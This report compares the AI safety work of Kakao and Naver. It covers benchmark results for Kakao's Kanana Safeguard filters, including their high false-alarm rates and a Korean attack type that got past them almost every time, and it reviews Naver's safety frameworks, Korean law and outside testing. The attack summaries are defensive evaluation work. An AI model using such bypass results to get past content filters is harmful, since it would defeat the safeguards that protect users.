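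The Prompt model did much worse. On three Korean sets of attacks and harmless prompts, it missed an average of 40 percent of the attacks and flagged 28 percent of the harmless prompts. Samsung also tested it on ordinary harmless text, such as exam questions, and it flagged 5 percent in Korean and 1 percent in English. In the hypothetical service above, a 5 percent rate would block 4,950 harmless messages a day.

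This is surprising because Kakao had tuned Prompt to avoid false alarms. The company considered it worse to block a normal user than to miss an attack, since Safeguard would still check the chatbot's reply. Samsung's results give limited support to that plan. Its researchers tested all three Kakao models together against three increasingly complex types of Korean attack. The first type succeeded 18.3 percent of the time, the second 7.8 percent and the third 99.7 percent. Samsung's pair of guardrails held the third type to 0.5 percent. Samsung had an advantage because it designed the attacks and had trained its own filter on 60 kinds of attack, but Kakao's models still stopped almost none of the third type.

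MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b* (2026), the model card for a guardrail called K-SafeGuard, looks more closely at false alarms in Korean. Many harmless Korean expressions contain alarming words, such as "drug gimbap", an addictively tasty rice roll, and "murder smile", a charming smile. On MarkrAI's test of such expressions, K-SafeGuard wrongly flagged 12.4 percent of the safe prompts. The next best guardrail, WildGuard, flagged 31.4 percent, so Kanana Safeguard, which was also in the comparison, must have flagged at least that many.

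Safeguard's F1 on this test was 0.745. On MarkrAI's three other tests, all Korean translations of English benchmarks, it scored between 0.766 and 0.804. It scored higher than Llama Guard 3 and far lower than K-SafeGuard on all four tests.

MarkrAI says most Korean guardrails make these mistakes because they were trained on translated English data. That explanation doesn't fit Safeguard well, because Kakao says it created most of the model's training data itself. K-SafeGuard is also built on one of Kakao's Kanana language models, which suggests the false alarms come more from how Kakao trained Safeguard than from any weakness of Kanana in Korean.

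All four companies reported the best result for their own model on their own data. Each company decides what counts as unsafe and how many borderline cases to include, then trains its model using similar definitions. A high internal score mainly shows that the model has learned its developer's definitions. The same Safeguard model's Korean scores range from 0.745 to 0.946, a much wider spread than most of the gaps companies advertise between competing products.

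### A more neutral test

Mozilla.ai has less at stake. It maintains any-guardrail, a software library that lets developers use many companies' guardrails through a common interface, as *Introducing any-guardrail* explains. Its documentation includes test results for each model. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if the dataset version, labels, metric, threshold and testing software all match. The pages for Llama Guard and for Kakao's model, *Kanana Safeguard*, list the same software and threshold, although they leave the dataset versions unspecified:

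| Test | Safeguard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, F1 | 0.863 | 0.830 |
| Aegis, F1 | 0.805 | 0.765 |
| OpenAI Moderation, F1 | 0.773 | 0.841 |
| JailbreakBench, F1 | 0.734 | 0.891 |
| XSTest, false positive rate | 49.2% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench, false positive rate | 59.3% | 12.6% |

The F1 scores are mixed, but the false positive rates differ widely. The Llama Guard results probably come from the library's default version, which has 1 billion parameters, so Safeguard lost to a much smaller model. *Wild Guard* reports an even lower false positive rate for WildGuard on XSTest, at 1.2 percent.

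XSTest and OR-Bench consist largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so Safeguard would flag far fewer than half of ordinary messages. The English results alone would also be weak evidence about a Korean service, because the datasets are mainly in English and Kakao optimised the model for Korean. But MarkrAI found a high false positive rate in Korean, and KT's numbers imply one too, so language is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Safeguard seems to be good at catching harmful text but poor at recognising harmless text on sensitive subjects. This would be a serious drawback for a chatbot that answers questions about health, crime news or sex education.

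A neutral test in Korean would help settle the matter. GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is independent, but IBM Research's article *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* lists its languages as English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

Developers may be able to reduce the false alarms themselves. Mozilla.ai's library returns only Safeguard's verdict, without a probability. KT's guardrail also outputs a single token, but KT uses that token's probability and lets users set how high it must be to flag a reply. Because Kakao's models are open, developers could do the same with Safeguard, for example by blocking a message only when the probability that it is unsafe is at least 95 percent. The guardrail would then miss more unsafe messages, and developers would have to measure how many.

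### Other limits

Safeguard can process a question and its reply together, but it does not take earlier turns into account, so it can miss a conversation that gradually becomes dangerous, like some of those in AssurAI. A developer could paste the earlier turns into the input, but Kakao did not design the model for that.

The categories are fixed. Kakao warns that SAFE means only that the model found none of its listed risks. The label therefore doesn't show that a message is harmless, and a service with other concerns, such as election rules or financial fraud by AI agents, would need additional checks.

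Kanana Safeguard and Kanana Safeguard-Siren are built for Korean. Kanana Safeguard-Prompt also handles English, because most attack prompts in circulation are in English and many Koreans read English well.

When a chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the guardrail must either delay the answer or judge incomplete text. KT simulated the second option by checking each reply about every 100 characters and stopping at the first unsafe verdict. Safeguard's F1 fell from 93.45 to 90.38 on KT's data and from 80.20 to 73.94 on Kor Ethical QA. Scores for KT's own model, which it had trained to judge partial text, barely changed.

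### Who uses the models

Mozilla.ai's library supports Safeguard and Siren but not Prompt. This support makes the two models easier to try, though it doesn't show how many services use them.

The clearest commercial adoption is by kt cloud, KT's cloud-computing subsidiary, which signed an agreement with Kakao on 25 June 2026 (김, 2026, *kt클라우드-카카오, 안전한 공공·금융 AI 만든다*). kt cloud will first connect Kanana Safeguard to RAG Suite 2.0, its platform for public-sector customers, where a chatbot looks up documents before answering. The companies also plan to offer customers Kakao's systems for evaluating models and for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking an AI service to find its weaknesses. kt cloud chose Kakao's guardrail even though KT had published test results in which its own performed better. The announcement does not explain the choice or report any tests on customers' data.

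Kakao is less clear about whether its own services use Kanana Safeguard. It says it started the project to make AI safe before launching services based on language models, which implies that it meant to use the guardrails itself. In August 2026 Kim Kyung-hoon spoke at a government council on protecting AI users about guardrails and how companies apply them. 박수형's (2026) account, *AI가 쏟아내는 불법·유해정보…가드레일로 막는다*, names no Kakao service that runs Kanana Safeguard. Kakao's published descriptions of the models don't name one either, and they don't include how many messages the guardrails block or how often users are wrongly refused.

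Kakao promised regular updates when it released the models. Samsung's tests in November 2025 and MarkrAI's in 2026 both used models with the original names and sizes, and Mozilla.ai's library still lists those names. Kakao could answer the main criticism of the current Safeguard by releasing an updated version and publishing its false positive rate on everyday Korean messages.

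## Naver's AI Safety Framework compared with Kakao's

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and shopping, payment and map services, and trains its own large language models, called HyperCLOVA X. On 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, it published the safety framework they require, the AI Safety Framework (ASF). Naver already had AI ethics principles from 2021 and an internal ethics consultation, CHEC, from 2022. The ASF added rules about extreme risks.

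### The rules of 2024

NAVER (2024) names two risks in its AI Safety Framework. The first is loss of control, which it defines as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

To address the risk of loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate "frontier" systems every three months. These are the systems with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years. Naver evaluates a system sooner if its performance rises sixfold.

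Performance is hard to measure on a single scale. A model that answers 20 percent of test questions correctly, for example, can't become six times better on that test. Naver therefore suggests using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as an indicator. If the last model it evaluated took 10²⁴ operations to train, a successor that took 6 × 10²⁴ would need an evaluation at once, while one that took 4 × 10²⁴ could wait for the quarterly evaluation. Compute is easy to count, but it doesn't reflect improvements from better data or new tools, so the quarterly evaluation is useful for detecting them.

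However, the document doesn't specify which tests Naver runs, which results would be alarming or how the company would respond to them. It also sets no evaluation cycle for "hyperscale" AI, the level below frontier, and doesn't state which level HyperCLOVA X belongs to. Naver's schedule specifies when to check for danger more precisely than anything in Kakao's framework, but it sets no threshold for stopping.

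The rules on misuse do include a stopping point. Naver sorts systems by purpose and by how much they need safety guardrails, meaning any technical or policy safeguards:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release and monitor | Withhold until further safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not release |

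If Naver trained a model for a public chatbot and testers found that it could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, Naver would withhold it under its framework, because the model has a general purpose and a high need for guardrails. Engineers would then train it to refuse such requests. If testers could no longer extract the instructions, Naver could release the model and monitor it.

A drug company then asks for a version that keeps the chemistry. Because this is a special purpose, Naver can offer it to authorised chemists at most. If one of them could still use it to design a weapon, the rule is not to release it at all. Much of the knowledge that makes the model useful for drug research also makes it dangerous, so the decision depends on where "low" ends and "high" begins, which Naver doesn't define.

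NAVER may also intend "do not release" as a delay rather than a permanent ban. In its announcement on the same day, it described holding back any system that needs extensive safeguards, whatever its purpose, until the risks are low enough.

At Naver, the Future AI Center, which brought together different teams, discussed possible risks. A risk management working group chose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. At Kakao, senior management makes the final decision. A board can overrule executives who want to launch a product, but only on issues that reach it.

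### From models to services

Naver published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Framework (ASF) on 7 July 2026 and presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said the problem had grown from making one model safe to safely running services that combine several models and serve tens of millions of people. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) quotes his speech at length.

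The change makes sense because the same model can be harmless when it summarises the weather and risky when it recommends a medicine. Naver also may not know how much compute went into training another company's model, which would make the sixfold trigger hard to apply to services that use it.

ASF 2.0 starts by pairing each of three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination (NAVER, 2026). Reviewers use the nine combinations to decide which risks to look for in a service. Naver has since divided the risks into 110 detailed items, according to *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유선희, 2026).

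Naver's economic categories cover a gap in Kakao's principles. Naver doesn't say whether its "ecosystem" includes the businesses that depend on a platform. If it does, the grid covers harm to a merchant whose goods an AI shopping agent unfairly ranks low. Kakao's principles have no obvious equivalent category for the independent taxi drivers on Kakao T.

A second matrix then determines how much care a service needs. The matrix's "special domain" covers uses that South Korea's AI Basic Act classes as high-impact.

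| Type of service | Naver's risk rating | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High | Impact assessment before launch, safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable | Safety measures suited to the service, set before launch |
| General domain, broad use or high expected impact | Notable | Safety measures suited to the service, set before launch |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low | Safety measures, then fixes after launch |

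None of these responses involves withholding the service. Naver says it uses safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its standards, which implies that a service can fail. But it doesn't publish the standards or commit to cancelling or delaying a launch after a failure.

The meaning of "special" has also changed. In 2024 it covered dangerous capabilities such as weapons chemistry, whereas the AI Basic Act's high-impact category mostly covers sensitive areas of life, such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. The change could affect how Naver classifies a cybersecurity model. *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* (Han, 2026) reports that Naver and LG are building two security models in the 700-billion-parameter class, which they plan to open to smaller security companies. Naver's model is the defensive one, but a model that is good at finding weaknesses to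 fix can also help an attacker. Naver would have had good reason to call this a special purpose under the 2024 rules and limit access to authorised users, but under ASF 2.0 the model could well count as a general service.

### CHEC 2.0 and the progress report

Service teams apply these rules through CHEC 2.0 (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations). In the original CHEC, reviewers talked with the people planning or building a service, from the first plans until after launch. Naver described it as a way to discuss improvements rather than a one-sided inspection. The new version covers safety as well as ethics and involves the AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026.

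The centre reports to the executive in charge of corporate responsibility, and Naver says it is independent. It is better placed than Kakao's AI Safety team was in 2024, when that team belonged to the unit building Kakao's AI services. A consultation can also catch problems while they are still easy to fix. But Naver hasn't said that the centre can block a launch, and reviewers who depend on a product team's cooperation may find it awkward to object late in a project.

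The first prominent service to go through CHEC 2.0 was AI Tab, a search agent that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Naver says it checked safety at every stage from design to launch (박, 2026, *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*). The beta opened to paying members on 27 April 2026, the full release followed in June, and more than 10 million people had used the service by mid-July (유, 2026, *네이버 'AI탭', 흥행가도···이용자 1000만명 돌파*). Naver therefore reviewed AI Tab before publishing the rules for the review, so outsiders couldn't check one against the other at the time.

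On 16 September Naver published an *AI Safety Progress Report* with examples of ASF 2.0 in real services (정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*). Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reports 110 risks and 10,000 checks, with separate treatment for services such as search, shopping and weather. This is evidence that Naver uses the framework on a fairly large scale. But the number of checks measures effort, and the safety of the services depends on how many faults the checks found, how serious those faults were and whether Naver fixed them before launch.

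### What happened to the loss-of-control rules

ASF 2.0 omits the 2024 framework's loss-of-control category, along with its quarterly evaluation and sixfold trigger. It also omits the "do not release" cell for misuse. Naver says the new list of risks builds on the misuse risks of 2024, and it now calls the earlier framework a "Beta".

It is less clear whether Naver has abandoned the old rules. ASF 2.0 doesn't expressly repeal them, and Naver's website carries a copy of the 2024 framework that names the AI Safety Center as its manager, so someone must have edited that copy in or after March 2026. Its evaluation schedule matches the one that CLOVA (2024), Naver's AI brand, posted in August 2024. Naver may therefore still evaluate its models every three months under the old document. But the company and the press both present ASF 2.0 as the updated version, and the new document doesn't mention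 Naver's earlier promise of such evaluations.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments require risk thresholds. Naver's 2024 framework met that requirement only in part, and ASF 2.0 on its own doesn't meet it. The timing is also odd, because Naver dropped loss of control from its main framework just as it was introducing agents that act for users, and it acknowledges in the same document that agents will bring new risks. A shopping agent is nowhere near capable of disempowering humanity, but Naver could have kept a short section on its most capable models with little effort.

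### Two approaches

| | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Loss of control and misuse | 110 items on safety, economic harm and discrimination | Technical and ethical risks, with twelve detailed risks in version 2.0 |
| What triggers a review | Three months or a sixfold rise in performance | Planning, launch and operation of a service | A product team's request, though some services only use a checklist |
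| Rule for withholding release | Yes, for misuse | None stated | Remaining risk must be "acceptable", which Kakao doesn't define |
| Final decision | Board | Board | Senior management |
| Published evidence | Research on Korean safety datasets | Progress report | Scores for two small models |
| Tools released | Korean datasets on bias and sensitive questions | No new tool in the framework | Three guardrail models, and a share in the AssurAI benchmark |

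The argument for explicit rules like those of 2024 is that some harms are irreversible. A company can correct a biased shopping recommendation after users complain, but it can't recall the instructions for a weapon. Managers also make worse decisions under pressure to launch, so it helps to set the limit before a product is at stake.

Such rules can also depend on the company that sets them. Naver wrote its own, interpreted their undefined terms, and then left them out of the next version. The rules may never have affected a product, since HyperCLOVA X might not have counted as frontier AI.

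Kakao's approach deals with harms that are already common enough for a company to measure whether its safeguards work, such as hate speech, sexual content and advice on self-harm. Because Kakao released its filters, other companies could test them and found that they flag far too many harmless messages on sensitive subjects. People outside Naver can't learn as much from a count of 10,000 checks. Naver has also released the KoSBi and KoBBQ datasets, which help developers test Korean models they can already use for social bias but don't show how Naver's own safeguards perform.

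A filter can't replace a rule about release, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter. Published error rates are probably worth more than a rule about biological weapons for Kakao's small Kanana-2 models, but the rule is worth more for a security model of 700 billion parameters. Naver has therefore given up explicit limits when it has most use for them. Kakao's position could also change quickly, because it could build a powerful model from another developer into its services even if it trains only small ones itself.

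### What the law requires

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to both companies. They must tell users in advance when a service uses generative AI, label its output, and give clear notice when that output could be mistaken for something real. Providers of high-impact AI must also manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users and ensure human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small for companies of this size, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

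The Act also requires developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If Kakao trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, it would use about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/500 of the threshold. A 700-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would use about 8.4 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, or fewer if it used only some of its parameters for each token. The duty therefore probably doesn't apply to Kakao's small models, but it could soon matter to Naver.

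Kakao and Naver use different techniques to label AI content. Kakao has a transparency guideline for its staff and uses SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which makes tiny changes to generated content that detection software can find. Naver joined C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where content came from, and says it was the first in Korea to do so. A C2PA record can describe a file's history in detail, but it usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is more likely to survive copying, though it carries less information. Neither helps users who don't check for it, so both companies still need visible notices. In ASF 2.0, Naver promises easily recognisable notices where AI content could mislead or harm people.

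### How much outsiders check

Both companies combine their own tests with outside ones, as 유선희 reported in October 2026. The outside tests vary widely in how much they can reveal.

Naver consults independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, and works with Seoul National University on AI policy. Its Self-Regulation Committee, which also discusses AI, met seven times between September 2023 and its second annual report in July 2025, according to AI Matters' *Naver Releases Annual Report on AI Safety and Commerce Improvements*. A committee that meets about every three months can comment on general policy but can't examine each new service. Kakao's panel of seven experts has a similar advisory role. Advisers may improve a company's decisions, but the company chooses what to show them and whether to follow their advice.

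Tests by outsiders give stronger evidence. In April 2024, Naver held a red-teaming challenge that covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation. Naver also works with the Telecommunications Technology Association, which helped develop AssurAI with Kakao. Kakao's guardrails have been examined most openly.

The Korean AI Safety Institute, a state-backed body that opened in November 2024, could be the most important outside tester. Kakao has an agreement with it, and Naver lists it as a partner. Until recently the institute kept its results private, so the public learned very little from these ties. 이나연 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that the institute decided in June 2026 to publish its results gradually and in more detail, covering major Korean and foreign models. If the institute names the models and explains its methods, readers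 will be able to compare Kakao's and Naver's models without relying on tests chosen by either company.

For now, outsiders have checked parts of the technology much more thoroughly than how either company makes decisions. Kakao's filters are the clearest example, followed by its language models. The public still depends on the companies to learn whether a review has ever stopped a bad launch. The institute's results will not settle that question, because it tests models, while both companies now attribute many of the risks to the services and agents they build from those models.
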